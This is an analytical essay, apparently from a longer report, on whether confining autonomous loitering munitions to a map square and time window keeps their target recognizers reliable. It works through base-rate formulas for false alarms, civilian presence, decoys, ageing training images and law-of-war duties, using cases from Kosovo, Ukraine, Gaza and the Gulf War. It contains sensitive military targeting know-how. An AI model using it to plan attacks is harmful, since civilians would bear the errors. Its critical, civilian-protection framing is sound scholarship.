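### Forecasting what the sensor will see

Since the early 1980s, military forecasters have dealt with light and weather more directly, by using computer programs to predict how well a particular sensor will work at a particular place and hour. A later program, the Target Acquisition Weapons Software, became a standard planning tool for the U.S. Air Force and Navy. The forecaster enters the type of sensor, the target and its background, the flight plan and the weather forecast. The program usually gives the greatest distance at which the sensor should detect the target or lock on to it.

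*Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics* divides the problem into three steps, which are the contrast between target and background, the loss of contrast in the air, and the performance of the sensor. In a simplified version for an infrared camera, the contrast that remains after R kilometers is

C(R) = C₀ × t^R,

where C₀ is the contrast at the target and t is the share that gets through each kilometer of air. Suppose the tank is 4 °C warmer than the grass and the camera needs 0.5 °C. If 80 percent gets through each kilometer in clear air, the camera can detect the tank from 9.3 km. If only 30 percent gets through in drizzle, the range is 1.7 km.

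The drizzle would also change the viewing angles. From a height of 1 km, a munition that can see no farther than 1.7 km detects vehicles only at depression angles steeper than about 35 degrees. If the engineers tested its recognizer between 10 and 30 degrees, every vehicle it detects in the drizzle is at an angle outside the tested range, even though the munition stays within the square, hours and altitude set in the order.

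Staffs can use forecasts like these to choose hours that suit the sensor. The U.S. Army manual describes products from the staff weather officer that identify when night-vision goggles will work. It also notes that some guided weapons have critical values for cloud-base height, because they lose their target if they fly into cloud. The Army states these values as heights, without translating them into a place or time, and staffs can write such weather minimums into orders.

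The predictions have their own errors. Given the same scenario, the program WinEOTDA always predicted longer detection ranges than another program, ACQUIRE, so a commander's idea of what the munition could see might depend on which one the forecaster used. The predictions also start from a weather forecast and can't be more reliable than it is. And they predict only detection. A pilot who knows that the sensor will pick up a vehicle at 1.7 km can plan to look more closely before attacking. The commander of the loitering munition needs to know how often its recognizer will mistake a truck for a tank at that distance, in that drizzle. The forecaster would need error rates that the engineers had measured in the rain to predict this.

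## Does a bounded area or period keep civilians out or their numbers known?

Even if the engineers have also measured the recognizer's error rates in drizzle, and every vehicle in the munition's square is within the recognizer's validity conditions, the commander can't tell how many of its alarms will be right. That also depends on how many of the vehicles are civilian.

The law of war requires precautions if any civilians may be in danger. One family in a farmhouse is enough, even if the recognizer never detects them. The recognizer's results depend instead on the mix of military and civilian objects it encounters. A depot with 60 parked trucks changes that mix far more than a village of 800 people who are all indoors, even if the trucks are empty.

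### How many alarms are right

In an invented example, a recognizer detects 90 percent of military vehicles, wrongly reports 2 percent of civilian vehicles as military, and sees each vehicle once. The kill box, the hours, the software and both error rates are the same on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the kill box contains 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, so the staff should expect 18 correct alarms and 0.4 false ones, which means 98 percent of alarms are correct. On Tuesday it contains 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles, so they should expect 4.5 correct alarms and 10 false ones, which means only 31 percent are correct.

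With M military vehicles, C civilian vehicles, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are correct = dM / (dM + fC).

| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 20 | 500 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 500 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |

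For given error rates, the share of alarms that are correct depends only on the ratio of civilian to military vehicles. With these rates, half the alarms are wrong when there are 45 civilian vehicles for each military one. If the commander wants 95 percent of alarms to be correct, there can be no more than about 2.4 civilian vehicles for each military one.

A loitering munition attacks only once. If it meets vehicles in random order and dives at the first one that sets off an alarm, the last column is roughly the chance that it hits a military vehicle. The bottom row describes a square that the enemy has left, so every alarm there is false. Even with only 20 civilian vehicles in the square, the chance of at least one alarm is 33 percent. The staff therefore need to know how many enemy vehicles remain, as well as how many civilian ones are there.

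The share of encountered objects within the tested range, q, does not reflect any of this, because it can be 1 in every row. A test report also doesn't show how many civilians the weapon will encounter, because the engineers chose how many images of each kind to include in the test.

Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. To make 95 percent of Tuesday's alarms correct without missing more military vehicles, they would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent, or one civilian vehicle in 2,100. To show this with 95 percent confidence, they would have to test the recognizer on images of about 6,300 different civilian vehicles and get no false alarms. Finding a square with less traffic may be easier than reaching and verifying that rate.

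### Estimating who is in the square

A kill box does not by itself keep civilians out. The staff tell their own pilots and artillery about it, but not civilians, so a farmer driving home won't know it is there. Unless soldiers close the roads, the staff have to estimate who will be inside.

Civilian numbers can be estimated from tables of how many people a type of building usually holds at a given time of day. A school might hold 400 people at 10:00 and nobody at 22:00, while an apartment block is fullest at night. This method suits a planned strike on a known building. It is much less useful for a munition that searches for vehicles, because knowing how many people are in a school helps little in estimating how many trucks are on the highway. War also changes the numbers, since the school may have closed or may hold 1,000 displaced people day and night.

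Staffs can also watch the area. If a drone covers the square from 14:00 to 16:00 for ten days and sees no civilian vehicle, the daily chance that at least one appears could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 60 such days the upper limit is 5 percent. Both figures assume that the days are alike and independent of each other, which is doubtful when the front is moving.

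An evacuation order should reduce the number of civilians, but the staff have to estimate how many people obeyed. In a town of 10,000, 200 people remain if 98 percent leave, and 800 remain if 92 percent leave. The order also puts people on the roads. For some hours there may be more civilian vehicles in the square than on any normal day, so the civilian share of vehicles may rise before it falls.

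The best check on these methods would be to compare the planners' estimates with a later count of the people who were there. Investigations of civilian deaths rarely allow this. The ones discussed below count the dead and injured but give no earlier estimate of how many civilians were in the area, so they provide no error rate for the methods. They also leave out the occasions when civilians were present and unharmed. They are more useful as evidence of how an assumption about civilians goes wrong.

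### A train on a bridge

In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop Yugoslav forces' campaign in Kosovo. A committee later reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In both attacks described here, people chose the targets, and no recognizer was involved.

On 12 April, an aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. While the bomb was in the air, a passenger train drove onto the bridge. The bomb hit the train, and at least ten people died. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the person guiding the bomb saw the train less than a second before impact. A German analyst argued from the cockpit video that the person had more time, and the committee concluded that they still probably had less than seven or eight seconds. The same person then aimed a second bomb at the other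 end of the bridge, and it hit parts of the train that had slid forward. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate it.

Civilians still arrived even though the attack was confined to a bridge about 50 meters long and the period that mattered for the first bomb was only its time in flight. An arrival is much less likely within such tight limits than in a 61 km² square over two hours, where a munition would have to handle many arrivals.

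### The convoy near Djakovica

Two days later, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles on the roads around Djakovica, in western Kosovo. Estimates generally range from 70 to 75 dead, with about 100 injured. The Yugoslav government said one column contained more than 1,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, who were going home in cars, on tractors and in carts. NATO first denied responsibility, then accepted it. Some facts remain unclear, including how many aircraft took part and whether there were one or two convoys.

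According to the ICTY's reconstruction, NATO crews saw a series of burning villages at about 10:30 and concluded that Yugoslav forces were moving from one to the next, setting fire to houses. A pilot saw three dark green vehicles of the same shape near the house that had caught fire most recently. He took them for troop carriers and bombed the first one at about 11:10. A second aircraft dropped a bomb at 11:48. A third found a large convoy on a main road southeast of Djakovica, identified it as military at 12:16, and attacked three minutes later.

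At about 12:40, someone expressed doubt because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. An order at around 13:00 suspended the attacks until the crews could verify the target. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye from 15,000 feet or higher, where the pilots flew to stay out of reach of air defenses. NATO had also received reports that Serb forces were using civilian vehicles. The committee found that the crews had not attacked civilians deliberately and recommended against an investigation, though it thought an earlier look from a lower altitude could have helped them. The committee also quotes Human Rights Watch, which concluded that NATO had not taken enough precautions.

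The attack lasted less than two hours from the first bomb to the suspension, so the munition's effective period of 14:00 to 16:00 would have been long enough for all of it.

The planners' methods would also have worked badly here. The troops burning villages were driving people onto the roads, so signs of nearby enemy forces were also signs of refugees. Neither a table based on normal traffic nor a count from the week before would have included these refugees. In the formula, C tends to rise in the same places as M and can rise much faster.

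The length of the convoy raised the doubt at 12:40. A recognizer that classifies one vehicle at a time would not detect that length, although engineers could write software that does. Someone would also need to receive the warning and call off the loitering munition. After the attack, the general in charge of NATO's air operations ordered crews not to attack military vehicles that were mixed with civilian ones. A recognizer could apply that rule only if it also reliably recognized the civilian vehicles.

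### People who stay in a declared zone

Civilians near the front usually have some warning, but events in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson are strong evidence against assuming that most people who remain are combatants. Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro, opposite Russian forces. *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on 91 interviews and more than 300 videos to document Russian drone operators' systematic attacks on civilians on the right bank since July 2024.

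Telegram channels linked to the Russian units declared a "red zone". Some posts included a map with about 45.5 square kilometers colored red, three-quarters the area of the loitering munition's square. They told civilians to leave, and said that anyone who moved inside the zone did so at their own risk and that any transport there was a legitimate target. The attacks covered a larger area than the one marked on the map.

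Thousands of people fled, but many stayed. Residents said those who remained were mainly older people with nowhere to go and people who had to care for relatives. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. A later report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) covers a longer stretch of the front and gives local authorities' figures of more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. By then, the channels had divided the red zone into sectors, each with its own drone teams.

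The drone operators who caused these deaths watched live video and chose their targets, and the commission found that they intended to hit civilians. It concluded that the attacks were war crimes and crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes in two places that also appeared deliberate. The case therefore provides evidence about who remains after a warning, but not about how well a recognizer would have told civilians from soldiers. It is an extreme test, because months of threats and killings would presumably persuade more people to leave than an ordinary evacuation order.

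Buses and taxis stopped serving the most dangerous places, so residents walked, sometimes for long distances. A recognizer looking for vehicles would have met fewer civilian ones, and a larger share of its alarms might have been correct, but any attack nearby would still have endangered the people on foot. Staff who relied on a drone's count of cars would have underestimated the number of civilians there.

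Even a count of people might have been too low. Residents told the commission that they stayed indoors as much as possible, went out on cloudy days or hid under trees to avoid being seen by drones, so an observation flight in clear weather would miss many of them. Hiding under trees would also put civilians at greater risk if the recognizer had learned to associate tree lines with tanks.

### A zone that moves

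In Gaza, the boundary has moved toward the civilians. The truce of October 2025 left Israeli forces in control of about 53 percent of the territory, behind a "yellow line" that they marked with concrete blocks. By October 2026 they held 70 percent, according to UN human rights office figures in *Gaza ethnic cleansing concerns rise with expanding Israeli occupation* (deHahn 2026). Gaza covers about 365 square kilometers, so the increase is about 62 square kilometers, almost exactly the area of the munition's square. An October 2025 estimate of the civilians behind the line would have left out everyone who lived in the added area.

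The Straits Times' *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* reports that the UN office had verified 453 killings since the truce by 5 February 2026, 152 of them near the line. By the end of July the figures were 331 of 1,076, again about a third, according to Lebanon24's Arabic article *UN Documents 1,076 Palestinians Killed in Gaza Since the Ceasefire*. The head of the UN office said that people often did not know where the line was or when it moved, and that troops might be shooting presumed civilians merely for being close to it. The Israeli military says that its troops fire near the line to stop militant threats. The UN's allegation concerns decisions by soldiers, so the figures do not measure a recognizer's mistakes. They also do not show how many people were behind the line, since a person can die near it without having crossed it.

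UN agencies and aid groups counted 196 people killed near Israeli deployments between October 2025 and April 2026, many of them reportedly while moving through areas without clear markings on the ground. Xinhua's *UN aid workers warn against expansion of Israeli-controlled areas in Gaza* (2026) reports the count and adds that the population now lives in ever smaller areas. Planners have to consider this side effect in any evacuation, because people who leave one area crowd the next and make the estimate for that area wrong too.

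### The law inside a zone

Civilians who ignore an evacuation order, or never hear of it, are still civilians, and a commander cannot remove their protection from attack by declaring a zone. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, they lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The rules for zones at sea are particularly explicit. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), whose rules legal and naval experts drafted between 1988 and 1994, states that a country at war cannot escape its duties by establishing a zone, and that the same law applies inside and outside it. The zone must be no larger and last no longer than military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The country must also publicly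 announce the zone's location, starting time and duration.

The *San Remo Manual* is not a treaty, and its drafters took part as individuals, not for their governments. But according to its abstract in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, they considered most of its provisions to be existing law. The manual covers only war at sea, so it binds nobody on land. Still, it is hard to see why declaring a zone around villages should remove duties that remain in a zone around fishing grounds. A kill box is weaker than a zone at sea in one respect, because an army has good reason to keep its boundary secret, which leaves civilians without warning.

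On land, too, commanders still have duties inside a zone to verify targets, limit harm to civilians and call off an unlawful attack. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) list these duties in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* and point out that the people who deploy an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know its exact targets, or where and when it will use force. It is unsettled how far in advance they can carry out these duties.

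In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) disagrees with what he describes as the Red Cross's position that an operator must fully verify the target before launch. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object that the weapon will attack, so it continues until someone or something has identified that target. If an operator sends a munition to look for a category of target, part of the verification can only happen after activation.

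The mix of vehicles matters on both views. If the staff must finish verification before launch, they have to know in advance that whatever the munition attacks will be military. They could plausibly know this about a square that contains only a tank company, but not about one with 500 passing cars. If the munition does part of the verification, the staff have to judge whether its identification is reliable enough, and an alarm that is right 31 percent of the time is poor verification. None of the rules sets a minimum percentage, but a commander who knew or could easily have learned that the highway was full could not defend the attack by pointing to the recognizer's 2 percent false alarm rate.

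Under the San Remo Manual, if it is doubtful whether a ship or aircraft exempt from attack is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. An officer can apply this presumption to the ship in front of him, but engineers must build it into a recognizer beforehand as a threshold. The threshold must be higher when civilian objects are more common, so one that suits an area on one day can be too low the next.

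### Remote seas and cleared ground

In some places, a commander can reasonably assume that no civilians are present, and armed forces have relied on this for decades. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles without an operator's input, entered service in 1980. Sari notes that militaries have so far used such systems mainly where civilians are mostly absent, against missiles, aircraft and other targets that are military by nature. The Red Cross's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians would keep them in similar surroundings.

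The formula supports this practice. If a desert square contains five military vehicles and one civilian vehicle, 92 percent of alarms on vehicles are correct even at a false alarm rate of 40 percent. Confining the weapon to an area without civilians therefore protects them even when the recognizer is far outside its validity conditions. The weapon may still attack boulders or friendly vehicles, but attacking a boulder only wastes a munition. In an open stretch of ocean or a strip of ground that an army fenced off years ago, a limit of place may prevent more false engagements of civilians than any likely improvement in the software.

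The assumption has to be correct, though, and it may encourage staff to choose riskier settings. If they believe a sea area is empty of civilians, they have reason to lower the recognizer's threshold so that it misses fewer warships. The recognizer is then much more likely to mistake a fishing boat that strays into the area for a warship.

To keep the assumption sound, somebody has to check the area before launch and watch for arrivals afterward. The San Remo Manual describes such monitoring for civil aircraft near naval operations. Under the manual, governments and air traffic authorities should set up procedures that keep commanders continuously informed of the routes, flight plans, radio channels and identification codes of civil aircraft in the area. They should also publish a notice warning pilots of the danger. If an aircraft enters anyway, military forces should use all available means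 to identify and warn it, such as comparing it with filed flight plans, calling air traffic control or sending a fighter to intercept it.

This is feasible for airliners because they file flight plans and carry transponders. Large merchant ships also broadcast their identity and position, but many small fishing boats do not, and a crew can switch the transmitter off. Tractors and people on foot usually have nothing comparable, so the army needs its own sensors, guards or barriers. After a few months, a fence that nobody patrols is weak evidence that civilians are absent, especially if a ceasefire gives people a reason to return home.

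The watchers also have to look beyond the boundary. Suppose it takes three minutes to detect a car, decide that it is civilian, and call off the munition. At 60 km/h the car covers 3 km in that time. To stop the munition before the car enters the 61 km² square, the army has to watch a 3 km band around the square as well, for a total area of about 185 km². It also needs a working radio link and a munition that responds to a recall or stops attacking when the link fails. The munition in the opening example could operate this way with nobody watching its video feed, as long as somebody watched the roads.

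## Does a bounded area or period limit decoys and altered targets?

Guards on the roads around the area where the munition operates can turn back a farmer's car, but they don't protect against a decoy, such as a wooden tank, that the enemy has already placed inside the area to draw an attack. The enemy also chooses how its real vehicles look, and it can change both the decoys and the vehicles' appearance in response to where and when attacks come.

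The staff learn more about a square's slopes by photographing it ten times than by photographing it once. If they send ten munitions into it, they also learn what the enemy keeps there, but the enemy learns which objects the munitions attack and at what hour, so he has good reason to change something. Even if he changed nothing and one of the ten munitions hit a decoy, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of decoys would run from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

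In Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), Thomas Withington, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, says Russia's air defenses have largely "given up their secrets" after years of fighting. He says Ukraine uses what it has learned to find gaps in them. An enemy could presumably learn about a recognizer in the same way.

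### Wooden tanks in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, controllers used a grid to direct aircraft to areas of Kosovo. Haun, who flew an A-10 attack jet there, saw more decoys as the war went on. He also saw Serbian troops take civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking, and drive them from village to village.

At the end of the war, NATO said it had disabled 150 of an estimated 400 Yugoslav tanks in Kosovo. By July its commander had lowered the figure to 110, and the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the tanks NATO thought it had damaged were wooden decoys draped with plastic sheeting. That month a NATO team visited 429 locations to check 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, the team found 26 destroyed vehicles on site and accepted another 67 hits based on several sources. It dismissed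 19 reports as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and attributed 9 to decoys.

Excluding duplicates, nine of 162 strikes, or about 6 percent, hit known decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 43 percent. It could be higher still, because a good decoy might look like a tank both to the pilot and on the cockpit video that the team used as a second source.

Newsweek later published a much lower count of destroyed vehicles. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* replied that Newsweek had relied on a working draft from one part of the assessment team. Their dispute over how many tanks NATO had destroyed did not make the number of decoys any more certain.

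Decoys can also affect which area the staff choose, because they usually pick a square where reconnaissance shows tanks. In Kosovo, Yugoslav units hid under trees and in villages, whereas decoys have to be seen to work. Suppose a province contains 100 tanks and 20 decoys, and a drone photographs 10 of the tanks and 18 of the decoys. Decoys are a sixth of the total but almost two-thirds of what the staff see, so the square that seems to hold the most tanks may hold mainly decoys.

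### Decoy drones over Ukraine

According to a RUSI report that Breaking Defense (2026) summarizes, Russian strikes on Ukraine now typically begin with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys, sent together to saturate air defenses. The best-known decoy is the Gerbera, a drone made of plywood and foam. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense*, said in November 2024 that a Gerbera cost a tenth as much as a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also builds. The prices in Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* imply that a Shahed costs 17 to 35 times as much as a Gerbera.

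Several sources estimate the share of decoys in Russian drone attacks on Ukraine. Figures from Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, appear in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) and in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles official counts for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, publishes monthly reviews.

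| Period | Decoys as a share of long-range drones | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | about 50% | Romanenko |
| October 2025 | about 40% | Ukrinform |
| September to December 2025 | 38 to 42%, by month | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | up to 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |

A source familiar with the Russian factory had also put the share at about half in late 2024, according to an Associated Press investigation described in Aktuálně.cz's *Tady něco nehraje*. Anokhin's table implies only 41 percent for February 2025, but Ukraine did not begin publishing the number of strike drones until September 2025. Anokhin assumes that 59 percent of the drones were strike drones in every earlier month, so the table is weak evidence against the Air Force's figure.

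From September 2025 to February 2026 the monthly share of decoys barely changed, which suggests that people can sometimes forecast a condition the enemy controls. The share varied much more between single attacks. On the night of 5 December, 300 of 653 drones were strike drones, so decoys made up 54 percent. In small attacks the share can fall to 20 percent. Anokhin notes that the share tends to rise with the size of the attack. Knowing the size would help a defender estimate the share on the night, but the attacker decides how many drones to send.

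The figures for autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile. Ihnat counted more than 4,000 jet-powered and 4,740 propeller-driven drones in October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 strike drones that month. If the two counts cover the same attacks, about 26 percent of the drones were not strike drones, and presumably most of those were decoys. But Frontliner puts decoys at 35 to 40 percent of the drones in large attacks, and says Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during the year.

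Frontliner also states that Ukrainian air defenses cannot tell the two apart. If so, the official counts must depend partly on wreckage and estimates.

A decoy design can also be armed later. In November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the Gerbera with a 25 kg warhead. Software trained to dismiss anything shaped like a Gerbera might now dismiss an armed drone. Ukrainian officials had already warned for two years that even the original could carry explosives.

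### Decoys and correct alarms

These counts don't show how often a recognizer would mistake a decoy for a target. Their effect on the loitering munition depends on that rate, which adds a term to the earlier formula for the share of alarms that are correct. If the square contains D decoys, and each sets off an alarm with probability g, then

share of alarms that are correct = dM / (dM + fC + gD),

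where M and C are again the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, d is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate for civilian vehicles.

In the earlier example with 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, the recognizer detected 90 percent of the military ones, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct. If the area also contains ten decoys that set off alarms as often as real military vehicles do, the staff should expect nine more false alarms, and the share of correct alarms drops to 66 percent. A test report includes the rate at which decoys set off alarms only if the engineers tested the recognizer on decoys, and only for the kinds they used.

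Halving the area does not change the 66 percent if it also halves the numbers of tanks, cars and decoys. A boundary improves the share only if it leaves out a larger fraction of the decoys than of the tanks, and the staff can draw such a boundary only if they already know which objects are decoys.

An attack on a wooden decoy tank is a false engagement, but often the only loss is the munition. The consequences are worse if the decoy stands in a farmyard with a family in the house.

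### Cages, shells, motorcycles and cars

Real vehicles at the front in Ukraine have also changed. Since 2022, crews on both sides have mounted metal cages on their tanks to protect them from drones. In spring 2024, videos from eastern Ukraine began to show "turtle tanks", Russian tanks under sheet-metal shells that hid the turret and much of the hull. Russian infantry also began using motorcycles and ordinary cars and vans, and by 2025 motorcycle assaults were common. The videos are good evidence that such vehicles exist, but not of how many there are, because people are more likely to post the strange ones.

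Much of the front moved slowly in those years, so a kill box with the same borders could have contained bare tanks in 2022 and tanks in protective shells, with motorcycles around them, in 2025. The crews were mostly trying to survive drones flown by people and probably gave little thought to recognizers, but a recognizer trained on images from 2022 would still have been used on vehicles that looked different from those in its training images.

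A shell around a tank hides much of what distinguishes it from other objects of that size. The recognizer may miss the tank or mistake it for a truck or a shed, even when the ground, angle and light match those in its tests. The loss of accuracy on tanks inside shells has to be measured separately, and no army appears to have published that measurement.

Motorcycles cause a different problem, because the recognizer looks only for armored vehicles. Suppose the enemy force in the square consists of 5 tanks and 15 motorcycles. If the recognizer reports 90 percent of the tanks, as it did in the test, it finds on average only 4.5 of the 20 vehicles. The detection rate in the test report is still correct for tanks, but it no longer shows how much of the enemy's force the weapon can find.

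A commander in that position may ask the engineers to add motorcycles, cars and vans to the target class. If 5 vans in the square carry soldiers and 50 identical ones carry civilians, the software cannot tell them apart from a picture of the outside. It reports both kinds at the same rate, so only 9 percent of its alarms on vans are correct. More training images would not help, because the difference is inside the van. Closing a road might help if it kept the 50 civilian vans out.

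### The age of the training images

The munition's two-hour effective period limits how long it may search, but not how old its training images are. If the engineers collected the last images on 8 March and the munition launches on 8 August, the newest images are 153 days old at launch and 153 days and two hours old when the period ends. Cutting the period to half an hour would reduce their age at the end by only 90 minutes.

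Russia's switch to jet-powered drones shows how much can change in that time. Russia launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026). *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ihnat spoke of a fivefold increase. Estimates of their initial share differ. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) counted 5,744 long-range drones in June, so 350 would be about 6 percent, but the head of a Ukrainian defense industry association told Rozouvan the share was around 15 percent. In the last full week of November, it was nearly 60 percent, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

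A hypothetical interceptor drone has a recognizer that correctly identifies 95 percent of propeller-driven drones and 40 percent of jet-powered ones, because its training images contain few jets. With June's mix of drones, it would be right 92 percent of the time, or 87 percent using the higher estimate of the jets' share. With late November's mix, it would be right about 63 percent of the time, however brief each flight was.

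Those accuracies are invented, but Ukraine's interception rates show a similar effect. In October its forces stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds and 66 percent of jet-powered ones, or 75 percent overall. If only 6 percent of the Shaheds had been jet-powered, the same two rates would have given about 88 percent overall. The jets' speed is probably the main reason for the difference, so these figures do not measure recognition. Ukraine also seems to have improved against jets, stopping 77 percent in that week of November, though one week is a short comparison.

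Armies don't appear to publish how often they retrain their recognizers or how much accuracy a recognizer loses as its training images age. The closest public case is Project Maven's recovery in Ukraine after retraining, but it provides neither a standard retraining interval nor a rate of accuracy loss. Engineers could measure that rate by leaving one recognizer unchanged and testing it each month on new labeled images from the same sector.

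Retraining makes the training images more recent, but it also produces a new recognizer, and the error rates in the old test report apply only to the old one. If the engineers retrain every month and need six weeks for a full test, the munition will always fly with software that they have not finished testing.

### Chaff between two warships

Friendly forces also use deception, and their own automatic weapons can respond to it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, U.S. and British warships were shelling Faylakah Island, which Iraqi troops held. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

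The US Department of Defense's official account, *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, confirms that the gun fired a quick burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One passed through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, and the rest bounced off. Nobody was injured.

The official account places the burst during an engagement in which HMS Gloucester, a British destroyer, shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later, after the Gloucester had left. In that version, another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned that a missile was probably coming. If that is right, the Missouri launched its chaff because of a false alarm, and the chaff caused a second false alarm on the Jarrett.

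The two accounts also describe the gun differently. The Department of Defense writes that it "malfunctioned", without giving a cause, while The War Zone writes that it locked on to the chaff clouds. If a part broke, the incident has little to do with recognition. But if the gun was in working order and the chaff met its criteria for a missile, the fault lay in those criteria. Phalanx in 1991 applied fixed rules to radar tracks and had not learned from images, so the incident cannot show how a trained recognizer would have behaved.

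The Missouri incident is still a severe test of limits on place and time, because Phalanx defends only the space close around its own ship and fires in bursts that last seconds. Those limits are far tighter than a map square and two hours, yet chaff from a friendly ship triggered the gun. Its rounds then flew beyond the space it was defending, because a limit on where a weapon may engage a target doesn't determine where its ammunition lands. Better coordination might have prevented this, since the Missouri's crew knew when they launched the chaff, but an attacking force wouldn't know when its enemy was deploying decoys.

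### The case for a short, secret period

A commander might answer that the enemy needs time to respond. If headquarters opens the kill box without warning and closes it half an hour later, the enemy has little chance to bring in decoys or disguise tanks. If the commander sends several munitions, the enemy also has less time to react after the first one hits something.

How much a shorter period helps depends on how many decoys are already in place. Suppose ten stand in the square at 14:00 and the enemy can add one every hour once he notices the attack. A two-hour period would end with at most 12 decoys, while a half-hour period would keep the number at ten, a sixth fewer. In Kosovo, decoys accumulated over weeks, so many would have been in place before a given mission began, and a shorter mission would still have encountered them.

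The argument is also weak against decoys that take only seconds to deploy, such as chaff. In Ukraine, attackers send decoy drones with the attack, so the side that chooses the time also brings the decoys. A short, secret period works best against measures that take more than a few minutes and that the enemy has not already taken. Those conditions are more likely to hold for an army surprised in a new place than for one that has faced drones for years and keeps cages on its tanks every day.

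The area and period also become harder to keep secret with repeated use. If headquarters authorizes attacks in the same square every day at 14:00, the enemy can work out the effective period without seeing an order. Changing the square each time makes the next attack harder to predict, but the enemy can still learn what the recognizer reacts to by studying the wreckage and the targets after each attack. The enemy can then use that knowledge anywhere along the front.

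## What does a smaller area or shorter period still achieve when the conditions do not hold?

Suppose snow falls on the loitering munition's map square the night before the attack, and the engineers never tested its recognizer on snow. Nobody knows how often it will mistake a tractor for a tank. If headquarters halves the square, the munition will come across roughly half as many tractors, trucks and sheds, so it will have roughly half as many chances to mistake one for a target.

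### Exposure and error rate

Call the number of non-targets that the munition meets its exposure. Then

non-targets the recognizer is expected to accept = exposure × false alarm rate.

A smaller area or shorter period still reduces the number of non-targets the recognizer encounters, even though unfamiliar conditions can raise its false alarm rate. If an area of 60 km² contains 60 non-targets, a recognizer with a false alarm rate of 2 percent would accept 1.2 of them as targets on average. If snow raises the rate to 20 percent, it would accept 12. Halving the area would halve both numbers, to 0.6 and 6.

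A shorter period reduces exposure less reliably than a smaller area. If the munition flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide, it covers the whole 61 km² square in 37 minutes, and more than three times in two hours. Cutting the period from two hours to one roughly halves the number of cars it scans on a highway, but the munition still scans every parked tractor at least once.

Extra passes over the parked tractors increase the risk of a mistaken acceptance if the recognizer's errors vary from one look to the next. If it has an independent 2 percent chance of accepting a given tractor at each look, the chance that it accepts that tractor at least once in three looks is about 6 percent. If it always accepts the same 2 percent of tractors because of their shape, extra passes make no difference.

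### A munition that can attack only once

The expected number of accepted objects overstates the number of false engagements, because a loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack. The classic theory of search, which Bernard Koopman began in the 1940s, did not cover searchers that are lost when they attack. David Jacques and Meir Pachter of the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology developed a model for this case. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) sets out an early version, and *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) extends it to recognizers whose threshold changes during the flight.

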